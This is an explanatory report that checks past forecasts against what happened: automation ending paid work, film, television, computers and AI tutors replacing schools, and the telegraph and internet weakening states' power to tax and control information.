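Steinmetz's prediction of a four-hour day was more accurate than it looks. Over the six-day week that many people worked in 1923, it comes to 24 hours, and the German average, spread over all 52 weeks, is about 26. But that average includes many part-time workers, and a full-time job in Germany still takes far more than four hours a day. In 1923 it would have been sensible to plan for shorter hours, but not to plan on living without a wage.

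### Forecasts of the end of paid work

In March 1964 a committee of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. One of the three revolutions was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which the committee expected to bring almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. Most people had a right to consume only because they had a job, and the committee thought this "income-through-jobs link" would leave the unemployed unable to buy what the factories made. It asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

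The argument resembles Scott's, with computers in place of electric power. Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, and the commission answered the argument in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), reporting that "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

The commission reasoned that if hours per worker stay the same, employment grows at roughly the rate of output growth minus productivity growth. If productivity rises by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, output must grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady. If output grows by only 3.5%, unemployment will rise, and people will probably blame machines. The commission found that productivity growth had sped up since the war, but not by enough to explain the high unemployment of the late 1950s and early 1960s. It blamed weak growth in demand, which the government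 could correct.

The commission's forecast was closer to what happened. American unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. A tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War helped, which fits the commission's view that the problem was weak demand. The two groups agreed more about policy than their forecasts suggest, because the commission also proposed a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

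Jeremy Rifkin, an American social critic, revived the forecast in *The End of Work* (1995), which warned of a "near-workerless world". He expected computers to eliminate jobs in factories, offices and shops at the same time, with no large new sector to absorb the displaced workers. The US unemployment rate fell from 5.6% in 1995 to 4.0% in 2000, and payroll employment grew from about 117 million in 1995 to about 158 million in 2024.

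The share of people in work is a better test than the number on payrolls, which can grow just because the population does. By that measure, paid work persisted in the United States. The share of people aged 16 and over who had a job was 55.7% in 1964, 62.9% in 1995 and about 60% in 2024. Women's entry into paid work explains much of the rise, and the ageing of the population explains much of the later fall. Among people aged 25 to 54, the share was about 80% in both 1995 and 2024.

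Rifkin was partly right about factories. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 1995 to under 13 million in 2024, though competition from imports caused some of the decline. The 1964 committee can also point to the growth of income without jobs. Government transfers rose from about 8% of Americans' personal income in 1970 to about 18% in 2022, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. But most of that money pays for pensions and health care, and transfers grew mainly because the population aged and health care became more expensive.

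### Cash machines and bank tellers

The economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) shows how a job can survive when a machine takes over its central task. American banks installed hundreds of thousands of cash machines from the 1970s onwards. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13. Fewer tellers made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more selling loans and other services.

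The drop in tellers per branch and the rise in the number of branches nearly cancel out. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, while 143 branches with 13 each employ 1,859, or 7% fewer. Bessen found that teller employment held up nationally and grew slightly after 2000. Cash machines were only part of the cause, because states and Congress had also relaxed limits on where banks could open branches.

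The number of tellers in the United States has since fallen, from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 by 2023, and government statisticians expect further decline. Customers moved to banking by phone and computer, and banks closed branches. Cash machines had made a branch cheaper to run, whereas phone banking gave people less reason to visit one. Anyone looking only at data through 2010 would have concluded from tellers that automation does not reduce employment. The decline shows only that an occupation can shrink, since banks still exist and most former tellers presumably found other paid work.

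### AI and employment since 2022

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment is for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to July 2025. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After controlling for firm-wide shocks, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment of software developers that age fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

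Allowing for firm-wide shocks rules out some rival explanations, such as a bad year at one company, but not causes that affect junior programmers in particular, such as technology firms' unusually heavy hiring of them in 2021 and 2022. The declines in the study were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, which is harder to explain by a general slump in hiring.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Comparing chatbot users with non-users, before and after the tools arrived, they ruled out average effects larger than 1% on either measure. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. This design is better than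 the American one at measuring who used AI, but the data end in 2024, and an average over all ages could hide a loss among new graduates.

In October 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution compared how fast the mix of occupations across the American labour market changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and in the years after office computers and the internet arrived. The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, but some of the change had begun earlier, and the researchers found no discernible disruption.

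Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at the AI company Anthropic, found a similar result in American household survey data. Unemployment had not risen systematically among the workers most exposed to AI. But people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, an estimate that was barely statistically significant. Such a fall in hiring can leave national totals steady, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce and many who miss one job take another. All four studies measure the effects of much weaker AI systems than employers could use by the end of 2026.

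## Did film, television and computers replace schools?

Film, television and computers have not replaced schools. Some forecasters set dates for the change, and schools still existed at every one of those dates that has passed. All three technologies entered the classroom, and computers went further than one well-known sceptic had predicted. Television also brought secondary schools to many Mexican villages that had none, which forecasters of replacement had not mentioned.

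### What Edison predicted about film

Thomas Edison, who had films and projectors to sell, told reporters for more than a decade that film would transform education. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) collects the interviews. In 1911 he planned to rent schools a set of films for eight dollars a week, and remarked that eight dollars wouldn't hire much of a teacher. By 1912 he had a list of about 4,000 subjects to film.

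In a July 1913 interview, which also ran in a newspaper as *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, Edison made two claims that people often conflate. He said, "Books will soon be obsolete in the public schools," and, "Our school system will be completely changed inside of ten years." Only the second claim has a deadline, 1923, and in it Edison predicted that schools would change, not that they would disappear.

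Edison made his most quoted forecast in *McClure's* magazine in November 1922, when he returned to the subject of textbooks. He expected film to "supplant largely, if not entirely, the use of text-books in our schools" within a few years. He put the efficiency of schoolbooks at about 2% and thought film could reach 100%, but did not explain how he would measure efficiency.

The education-technology blog Hack Education interprets Edison as predicting that film would replace teachers as well as textbooks. His remark about the eight dollars partly supports that reading. But in November 1912 he said that film would free the teacher from a monotonous treadmill and make her work more interesting, so he evidently expected teachers to keep their jobs.

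By 1925 Edison admitted that film was being used mainly for entertainment and that educators had not responded. He then repeated his forecast with a new deadline, saying that in ten years textbooks, as the main means of teaching, would be as obsolete as the horse and carriage. They were still the main means of teaching in 1935. The school system also grew, with enrollment in American public high schools rising from about 0.9 million in 1910 to 4.4 million in 1930, though film did not cause the increase.

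### Radio and television in the classroom

Larry Cuban, a Stanford historian of education who had been a teacher and a school superintendent, studied how teachers used each new device. In *Teachers and Machines* (1986), he describes a cycle that repeated with each one. People outside the classroom made extravagant claims for it, researchers found that teachers seldom used it, and reformers then blamed the teachers. Radio, for example, spread quickly through American homes in the 1930s, but a six-year study concluded in 1943 that it "remains a stepchild in education".

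The Ford Foundation paid for much of the early use of television in American schools, partly because there were too few teachers for the growing number of children. Researchers generally found no substantial difference in standardised test results between televised and ordinary lessons, yet television did not replace teachers. Cuban's explanation is that teachers adopt a machine when it helps with something they have already decided to do, and that a textbook and a chalkboard suit the interruptions of a normal school day better than a broadcast does.

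### American Samoa

American Samoa was a promising place to test whether television could take over a school system. The fullest account of the attempt is *Bold experiment* by Schramm, Nelson and Betham, which Hack Education (2015) summarises. When H. Rex Lee became governor of the small Pacific territory in 1961, most elementary schools were one-room buildings without walls. No teacher held a mainland teaching certificate, and elementary teachers did only slightly better than their pupils on a reading test in 1967. Annual spending was about $50 per pupil, compared with $487 on the mainland.

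Lee believed in television and commissioned a study from the National Association of Educational Broadcasters. In January 1962 its team recommended making television the main form of instruction. It also recommended a new curriculum suited to Samoa, at least a year of planning, and teaching English as a second language after children could read Samoan. Congress approved roughly $1.6 million for the television system and $3.2 million for new schools. Lee's administration never seriously considered the obvious alternatives of training the Samoan teachers better or bringing in teachers from the mainland.

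The station went on air in October 1964, when builders had finished only four of the 26 new schools. Two months later Time's *Growing Up in Samoa* reported that the whole school system had been "turned over to television". About 300 classrooms eventually received the broadcasts. Under the September 1965 timetable, pupils in grades 7 and 8 spent ten minutes preparing for mathematics, watched a 20-minute lesson at eight o'clock, and then did 25 minutes of follow-up work with their own teacher before preparing for the next broadcast. Teachers had printed instructions for what to do before, during and after each programme.

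The station broadcast more than 6,100 lessons a year, about 2,000 hours, which was far more local programming than even the largest commercial stations in the United States produced. To keep up, each studio teacher had to produce 10 to 15 programmes a week, and quality suffered. Worksheets often reached the classroom long after the lesson. A class that needed another day on fractions could not have one, because the next lesson was broadcast on schedule.

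Teaching in English made the timetable even more rigid. The planners ignored the advice about English and made it the language of instruction after the third grade, so television teachers of science and social studies could use only words that the English course had already introduced at that grade.

President Lyndon Johnson visited a Samoan school and said the children were learning twice as fast as before, but there were no baseline test scores to support this. Nobody systematically surveyed teachers and pupils until 1972, eight years after televised lessons began. In that survey, 70.6% of fifth graders said they learned better with television, but only 23.5% of twelfth graders did.

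In 1973 officials let teachers decide whether to use the broadcasts, and use fell quickly. High schools had given up television lessons by 1975. By 1979 the studio, which had once made about 6,000 programmes a year, was making a single series. The survey results suggest that television suited younger children better. In *A Study Of The Attitudes Of Public School Teachers Toward Instructional Television*, Faleali'I (1976) still advised the education department to encourage it in elementary schools.

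After piecing together the surviving test scores, Schramm and colleagues could not tell whether television had succeeded or failed, except that it "did not accomplish the expected miracle". Schramm had no obvious reason to be harsh, as his own earlier reports had helped persuade Johnson that the project was working. The project's clearest effect was on school budgets, because excitement about television helped persuade Congress to spend more on Samoan schools. Spending per pupil reached $1,041 by 1980, more than a sevenfold rise after inflation. Schools in American Samoa survived, with better buildings, and television became an optional supplement.

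### Mexico's television schools

Mexico has taught by television since 1968 and still does on a very large scale. Its *telesecundarias* are lower secondary schools, for pupils aged about 12 to 15, mostly in rural areas that could not recruit a specialist teacher for each subject. *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations* (Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, 2025) describes a typical hour, in which pupils in an ordinary classroom watch a 15-minute lesson made in a central studio, then work for 35 minutes from a printed guide. One teacher covers every subject, answers questions and marks the work, whereas a class in a standard school has six to eight teachers. A television school costs about half as much per pupil to run as a standard one.

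Mexico's education ministry, the Secretaría de Educación Pública, counted 1,339,247 pupils in telesecundarias in 2024–25, or 21% of all lower secondary pupils. They attended 18,929 schools with almost 72,000 teachers.

Fabregas and Navarro-Sola estimated the long-run effects of television schools by comparing people who grew up with many nearby and people who grew up with few. They used data on school openings between 1980 and 2000 and the 2010 census. High exposure raised the share who finished lower secondary school by eight percentage points and hourly earnings by about 8%, but it did not raise the share who finished upper secondary school. Most of the pupils would otherwise have been out of school. The census records only where adults lived in 2010, so migration could distort the result, though the researchers' checks suggest that it does not explain it.

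Pupils who could choose their school also seem to have done well. *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education* (Borghesan and Vasey, 2024) accounted for how families choose schools and estimated that the average pupil learned more mathematics and Spanish in a year at a telesecundaria than at a traditional school.

In Mexico, television took over much of the specialist teacher's job, roughly as Edison's admirers expected film to do. But pupils still attended a school, with a building, a timetable, a class and an adult in charge, and television increased the number of children who did so. The difference from American Samoa probably has a lot to do with what schooling was available without television. Samoan high-school teachers and pupils compared the broadcasts with the lessons they could have had instead, while much of rural Mexico had no other secondary school.

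### Computers, and a sceptic who was half wrong

Forecasts about computers in schools began before most people had seen a computer. In 1961 *Popular Science* wrongly predicted that half of all students would be using teaching machines by 1965, according to Hack Education. A 1981 children's book described a more distant future in which "there could be no schools and no teachers" because everyone would learn at home from a computer that talked like a teacher.

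Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped create the children's programming language Logo, told *Popular Computing* in October 1984, "There won't be schools in the future." He thought the computer would "blow up the school", which he defined as classes, teachers running exams, children grouped by age, and a curriculum. He expected this only where children had access to computers "on a sufficient scale", a condition that many people who quote him leave out but Cuban (2012) includes in *The technology mistake*.

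Papert gave no date, so any verdict on his prediction is provisional. He also never defined "sufficient", so a defender could say that the condition is still unmet. But by the early 2020s most American school districts were issuing a laptop or tablet to every secondary pupil, which is far more computing power than anyone in 1984 could have given a child. Those pupils still sat in classes by age, followed a curriculum and took exams, so school as Papert defined it has persisted.

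Cuban made the opposite forecast in *Teachers and Machines*. He predicted that computers would seldom take up more than 10% of weekly teaching time in elementary schools, even in favourable conditions, and that general use in secondary schools would not exceed 5%. For some years he looked right. In *The Truth About Technology* (1993), he reported that the share of American schools with computers had risen from 18% in 1981 to 98% in 1991, but that the pupils who used them did so for little more than an hour a week, about 4% of teaching time.

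In *Confessions of a Skeptic of Computers in Schools (Part 2)* (2015), Cuban wrote that his prediction about classroom computer use had been inaccurate and had "died a quiet death". He guessed that over 30% of teachers now used devices in lessons at least once a week, and another 30–40% at least once a month. He had twice called for schools to stop buying computers for a while, but nobody had listened.

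Cuban may have conceded slightly too much, because his prediction was about the share of teaching time, while his later figures measure how often teachers used a device at all. A teacher who uses laptops for one 45-minute lesson in a 30-hour week is using them for 2.5% of the time, well below his old limit of 5%. But many schools had by then given every pupil a laptop, and it is hard to believe that they stayed below that limit.

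Cuban had also predicted that teachers would fit computers into fairly traditional lessons, which would disappoint enthusiasts. He thinks that part held up, and scores himself at 50%. In an interview published as *The dubious promise of educational technologies* (Cuban and Jandrić, 2015), he forecast that in about 2040 well over 90% of American schools will still have buildings and group children by age. He also dismissed "deschooling", the social critic Ivan Illich's 1971 proposal to replace schools with networks through which people could find learning materials, teachers and fellow learners. The internet now provides all of these, but Cuban objects that schools also look after children and bring them up as members of a community.

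### The internet and online courses

In 2004, Bob Metcalfe answered a survey about the next decade by saying that the internet would not be in schools but would replace them, which implies a deadline of 2014. Part of his statement was already out of date, because practically every American public school was connected by 2003. By 2014 American schools had the internet and about 50 million pupils, so the grade is "persisted". In the same answer, which Elon University reproduces, Metcalfe predicted that video blogs would replace television channels and that people would stop moving to cities.

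*Disrupting Class* (2008), by the business professor Clayton Christensen with Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson, made a more careful forecast, predicting that half of all American high-school courses would be online by 2019. Enrolments in online courses had grown from about 45,000 in 2000 to about a million in 2007, roughly 1% of the total. To project this trend, Christensen and his co-authors used a method that has worked for many industrial products. They plotted the ratio of new to old on a logarithmic scale, where the points often form a straight line, and extended the line. To go from 1% to 50% in twelve years, the ratio of online to classroom courses has to rise from 1:99 to 1:1, or about 47% a year.

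Growth slowed long before that. In 2017–18, only about a fifth of American public schools offered even one course entirely online, according to federal statistics. The share was higher among high schools, but online courses were still far from making up half of all courses. The early growth came largely from courses that schools could not otherwise offer, such as advanced subjects that few pupils wanted to take, or repeats of courses that pupils had failed. The book itself recommended starting with these. Their growth was probably a poor guide to what schools would do with ordinary algebra, for which they already had teachers and classrooms.

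### Universities

The management writer Peter Drucker told *Forbes* in 1997 that "thirty years from now the big university campuses will be relics", and added that universities would not survive. His deadline is 2027. American colleges and universities had about 14.5 million students in 1997 and have about 19 million now, and the big campuses are among the most secure. Drucker was right that much teaching would move online. By 2022 about half of American students were taking at least one course online, and about a quarter were studying entirely online. Most of them, however, were enrolled at universities that also had a campus. Unless the institutions collapse within months, the outcome will be graded "persisted".

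Christensen predicted repeatedly that half of American colleges would go bankrupt. In 2017 he gave them ten to fifteen years, so the deadline falls between 2027 and 2032. Bankruptcies on that scale were always unlikely, because a college that files for bankruptcy loses access to federal student aid, so failing colleges usually close or merge instead. Closures and mergers are therefore a fairer test. The number of degree-granting institutions fell by 17%, from 4,726 in 2012–13 to 3,931 in 2020–21. Small private colleges have continued to close since, and more will probably close as the number of school leavers falls. But most of the decline was among for-profit colleges, many of which were in trouble with regulators and had students who could not repay their loans. Christensen was right that many colleges were fragile, but half still looks far too high, and online competition explains only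 some of the closures.

Sebastian Thrun, who had taught an online Stanford course on artificial intelligence to 160,000 people, told *Wired* in 2012 that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. He hoped his company, Udacity, would be one of them. The fifty years do not end until 2062, but higher education has so far moved in the other direction. UNESCO counted 264 million students in higher education in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2000, and they attend many thousands of institutions.

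Few students finished the kind of free online course behind Thrun's forecast. *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, found that about 3% of all participants in Harvard's and MIT's online courses in 2017–18 completed their course. That figure makes the courses look worse than they were, since many people sign up out of curiosity and don't plan to finish. Among those who paid for a certificate, 46% completed. Thrun told *Fast Company* in late 2013, "We have a lousy product," and had by then given up on the original idea.

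### Schooling without school buildings

In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools to about 1.6 billion students because of Covid-19. For a few months, far more teaching took place online than *Disrupting Class* had predicted. Where few families had internet access, governments used older technology. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola note that over 60 low- and middle-income countries broadcast television lessons to children at home.

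The Netherlands should have been one of the easiest places for remote schooling to work, because its schools closed for only about eight weeks and nearly every home had broadband. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) compared Dutch pupils' progress in 2020 with that of earlier years. Pupils lost about a fifth of a school year, nearly as long as the schools were closed, so they had learned little or nothing at home. The loss was up to 60% larger among children whose parents had little education. Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell (2023) later combined 42 studies from 15 countries and put the average loss at about 35% of a school year.

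This was a test of emergency remote teaching, with anxious families, parents trying to work in the next room, and a week or less to prepare. A well-planned online school might do much better. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that children with a computer and good lessons will mostly teach themselves. They also fit the evidence from Mexico, where pupils learned from a screen but in a classroom with an adult. Borghesan and Vasey contrast that arrangement with pandemic schooling.

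Almost all pupils went back when schools reopened after the pandemic closures. Federal surveys found that 5.2% of American children learned at home in 2022–23, including those in full-time online schools, up from 3.7% in 2018–19. The closures seem to have made learning at home a lasting choice for a minority of families. In *Predictions about Technology in K-12 and Higher Education for 2025*, Cuban had expected online learning to spread "slowly, very slowly" and schools to go on grouping children by age. He was right apart from the closures, since he did not foresee the pandemic.

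### Trials of AI tutors

Unlike film and television, an AI tutor can answer a particular child's question. Several randomised trials published in 2026 tested how much this helps.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Google's Gemini for two of their four weekly lessons over eight weeks. In those lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs with the AI, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Test scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the other classes, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.027 to 0.488. Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm to write and score the tests.

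Pupils who started out stronger gained more. The estimates imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. Google and Fab AI describe the teachers' contribution as being as essential as the AI's, so the trial is evidence only for AI used with teachers.

The results in Tennessee were less impressive. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. They randomly assigned some grades to use the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily sessions for pupils who were behind in mathematics. The other grades had their usual help, which often included other software. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

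Pupils hardly used the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median pupil consulted it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Cuban found that teachers left machines idle in the 1980s, but in this case the pupils did so, even though the tutor was one click away and a teacher was in the room. LA School Report describes a similar problem with another AI tutoring programme, which pupils used for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the planned two half-hour sessions.

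*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a British trial that compared an AI tutor with ordinary revision for the GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. The effect was larger in this trial, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. But 30.7% of the pupils never took the final test, and dropout was higher in the group without the tutor, which could have biased the result in either direction.

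An AI tutor's effect on learning also depends on its design. Oreopoulos and Low cite a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided this harm. At university level, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit from tools that instructors designed for their own classes. Some tools answered questions about the course, some set practice exams, and others coached students through a problem without giving the solution.

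*StudentBench* (2026) is the trial that came closest to testing whether a technology could replace human teaching. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI planned the lessons, taught them by text and wrote the practice problems, with little guidance from the researchers. Students learned as much from it as from the human tutors. Early studies of classroom television also found that students did as well on tests as those taught by teachers, but schools kept their teachers. Private tutors for adults may be easier to replace than schoolteachers, because a student preparing for the GRE wants a higher score and doesn't need supervision during the day.

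## Did the telegraph and the internet weaken the state?

Neither the telegraph nor the internet has weakened the state in the ways people forecast. Governments in rich countries take a larger share of national income in tax than they did when the web began, and many more governments cut off their citizens' internet access now than ten years ago. The forecasters were more accurate about narrower points, such as the spread of encryption and remote work.

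### Forecasts of peace

The earliest forecasts about electrical communication concerned war between states. In *The Story of the Telegraph* (1858), which celebrated the first transatlantic telegraph cable, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote, "It is impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist." The cable failed after about three weeks, and a lasting one did not open until 1866. In between, the United States fought a civil war and came close to war with Britain after the US Navy seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail ship. Some historians think slow mail helped keep the peace in that dispute by giving both governments weeks to calm down.

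In 1870 a telegram helped start a war between France and Prussia. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, received a telegraphed report from his king, shortened it so that it read like an insult to France, and gave it to the press. France declared war six days later.

The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi made the best-known forecast of this kind. *Marconi's Plans for the World*, Ivan Narodny's 1912 interview with him for *Technical World Magazine*, quotes him as saying that the coming wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". The First World War began less than two years later.

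Marconi's wireless era was a time, "within the next two generations", when power, heat and light would travel without wires, as radio messages did. That time has not come, so the wars since 1912 do not strictly test his claim about peace, but his forecast of wireless power has clearly failed. He never explained why war would become ridiculous, and he listed "military purposes" among the possible uses of the new waves. He also did not expect a weaker state. He thought governments would have to own all the great sources of power, and that railways, ships and factories would then pass into public ownership too.

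Governments soon used both technologies in war. Within hours of declaring war in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables. Germany then had to rely on radio and on other countries' cables, which the British could monitor. In 1917 Britain intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister offered Mexico an alliance, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

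### Four forecasts about the internet

Timothy May, a retired Intel physicist, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in mid-1988 and posted it to a mailing list of privacy-minded programmers in 1992. He expected encrypted networks to let people trade and sign contracts untraceably, without learning each other's legal names. He wrote that this would "alter completely" the nature of government regulation and "the ability to tax and control economic interactions".

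May set a deadline only for the tools, which he thought would become "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable" in the next ten years. He compared their effect to that of printing, which had "altered and reduced the power of medieval guilds", so the outcome he described is closest to a reduction in the state's power. He did not write in the manifesto that states would end. In his email, the phrase "collapse of governments" appears only in a list of interests in his signature.

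In 1996, the United States made it a crime to post indecent material online where children could see it. John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, responded angrily in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather," and denied that they had any means of enforcement worth fearing.

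Much of the declaration is a demand to be left alone, which can't be judged right or wrong, but Barlow also made a forecast. He accused China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States of putting up "guard posts at the frontiers of Cyberspace", and predicted that these might work "for a small time" but would fail once digital media were everywhere. The main indecency provisions of the American law that had provoked him did fall the next year, but through a Supreme Court ruling that they violated the right to free speech.

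The most ambitious forecast came from *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson, an American investment writer, and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London. They argued that the size of governments depends on how profitable large-scale violence is. A government can seize a factory or a farm, but they thought it would soon be unable to seize wealth that existed as encrypted information. They compared taxpayers to a farmer's cows and wrote, "Soon, the cows will have wings." They expected that talented people would be able to earn money anywhere and keep it out of reach, so governments would have to compete for them as shops compete for customers.

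Davidson and Rees-Mogg predicted that computers would "subvert and destroy" the nation-state. They expected its taxing capacity to "plunge" by 50–70%, and although they named no year for this, they expected the state to shrink radically "early in the new millennium". They predicted that by 2025 the online economy would have many millions of participants and "No cybertaxes and no cybergovernment". They qualified their central claim slightly, writing that the nation-state would not survive in anything like its present form "if our reasoning is correct, and we believe it is".

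In the 2004 Pew and Elon survey, Moira Gunn predicted a weaker nation-state and "the rise of the sovereignty of the individual". Her implied deadline was 2014.

The four forecasts contain three claims that can be checked against later events: states would lose the power to tax mobile people and capital, lose control of information, and break up into smaller or private jurisdictions. Only Davidson and Rees-Mogg made all three at length.

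### Taxing people and money that can move

Tax revenue has grown faster than the economy. Across the 38 mostly rich countries in the OECD's *Revenue Statistics*, governments collected an average of 34.1% of GDP in taxes in 2024, the latest year with figures and the highest level on record. The average was about 25% in 1965 and about 33% in the late 1990s, when Davidson and Rees-Mogg were writing.

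A fall of 50–70% from 33% would have left the average between about 10% and 17%. Among the 36 member countries with figures for 2024, even the lowest-taxed, Mexico, collected 18.3% of GDP, according to the OECD (2025). Denmark collected the most, at 45.2%. Poorer regions tax less, but their revenues show no sign of collapse either. The OECD's *Income taxes boosted Asia-Pacific tax revenues in 2024* (2026) puts the average for 38 Asia-Pacific economies at 19.7%, after four consecutive annual increases.

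These ratios miss whatever people hide, since income that escapes the tax office may escape the GDP statistics too. But governments also have far more money to spend after inflation than they did in 1997. It would be hard to explain who is paying all this tax if a hidden online economy had become the world's largest, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected by the 2010s.

Higher revenue from taxes on labour accounted for the OECD's record in 2024, which helps to explain why the forecast failed. Most people earn wages from an employer in the country where they live. The employer deducts the tax before paying them and has to report their salary, so encryption does not hide it.

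Davidson and Rees-Mogg were partly right about remote work. In *The Sovereign Individual*, a sympathetic commentary on their book, Anderson (2024) counts remote work among their successes, along with online learning and digital cash, and credits the pandemic with speeding up the change. Americans have worked from home on roughly a quarter of their paid working days since 2022, up from about 7% in 2019. But most remote workers live in the same country as their employer, so working from home does not change which country taxes them. The few who move abroad usually owe tax in their new country.

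The forecast has more support for companies, which can move their profits more easily than people can move house. The average corporate tax rate fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s, partly because countries were competing for investment. In *The Missing Profits of Nations*, Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shifted 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

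Even so, company taxes supplied an average of 17.3% of tax revenue across 135 jurisdictions in 2023, up from 12.3% in 2000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OECD Report* (2026). The long fall in company tax rates has also stopped. The average rate rose slightly in 2025, for the third year running, according to Fair Tax Mark's *Corporate income tax contribution across the world is the highest this century*.

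Governments also learned to co-operate, which Davidson and Rees-Mogg had not expected. Since 2017, tax authorities in more than a hundred jurisdictions have exchanged details of bank accounts held by each other's residents. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion by wealthy people had fallen by about two-thirds in under ten years. Governments also collect "cybertaxes". The European Union charges value-added tax on downloads and streaming, and in 2018 the US Supreme Court allowed states to require out-of-state online sellers to collect sales tax. Governments have had to work harder to tax capital, but they collect more from it than before.

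### How a government reaches a foreign website

Barlow's claim about enforcement had some basis, since a government usually cannot arrest or fine someone who publishes from another country. In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu explain why this matters less than Barlow thought.

A foreign website needs help from firms inside the country to reach anyone there. A network operator has to carry the data, a search engine has to list the site, and a bank or card company has to process any payment. These firms have offices, staff and bank accounts within the government's reach, so the government orders them to block the site and threatens them with fines, loss of their licence or prison if they refuse. Most obey, because one foreign website is worth much less to them than their local business. The users live in the country too, and punishing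 a few can deter many others.

In 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, could do little about casino websites based in the Caribbean, so he pressured Citibank, whose customers were placing bets with its credit cards. Citibank agreed to block the payments. The casinos stayed online, but many New Yorkers could no longer easily pay them.

Goldsmith and Wu also describe a 2000 case in which a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its users were. Experts advised the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and Yahoo was already showing advertisements in French to visitors from France. It also had a French subsidiary with assets the court could seize. In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions altogether, but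 denied that the ruling was the reason.

Neither blockade was complete, and Goldsmith and Wu do not think either had to be. People who really want a forbidden page can often get it, just as people who really want illegal drugs can often buy them. But if the law makes something slow, expensive or risky to get, most people will do without it.

Brazil used almost every step of this method in 2024. The social network X had closed its Brazilian office and refused to block certain accounts, so a Supreme Court judge ordered network operators to cut it off. He threatened to fine people 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000) if they reached X by other routes. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet provider that Elon Musk controlled along with X. After about five weeks, X blocked the accounts, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative in Brazil.

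The method works less well for a small country where a large platform has few customers and no office to raid, because the government has little to threaten it with. Even Canada had only limited success. When it passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay publishers for news, Meta complied by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there, so the publishers got nothing from Meta and lost readers.

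Barlow's declaration conceded the point that Goldsmith and Wu's argument depends on. He wrote that people online would declare themselves immune to governments "even as we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies", and people have good reason to care what a government thinks of their posts if it can imprison them for posting.

### Who controls information?

Freedom House, an American organisation that campaigns for democracy, scores countries each year on how freely people can use the internet. In 2026 it recorded a decline for the sixteenth year in a row. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries assessed and improved in 8. Freedom House had paused its coverage of 34 other countries, so these totals are not directly comparable with earlier ones. But the pattern was similar in the broader *Freedom on the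 Net 2025* (2025), where conditions worsened in 27 of 72 countries and improved in 17.

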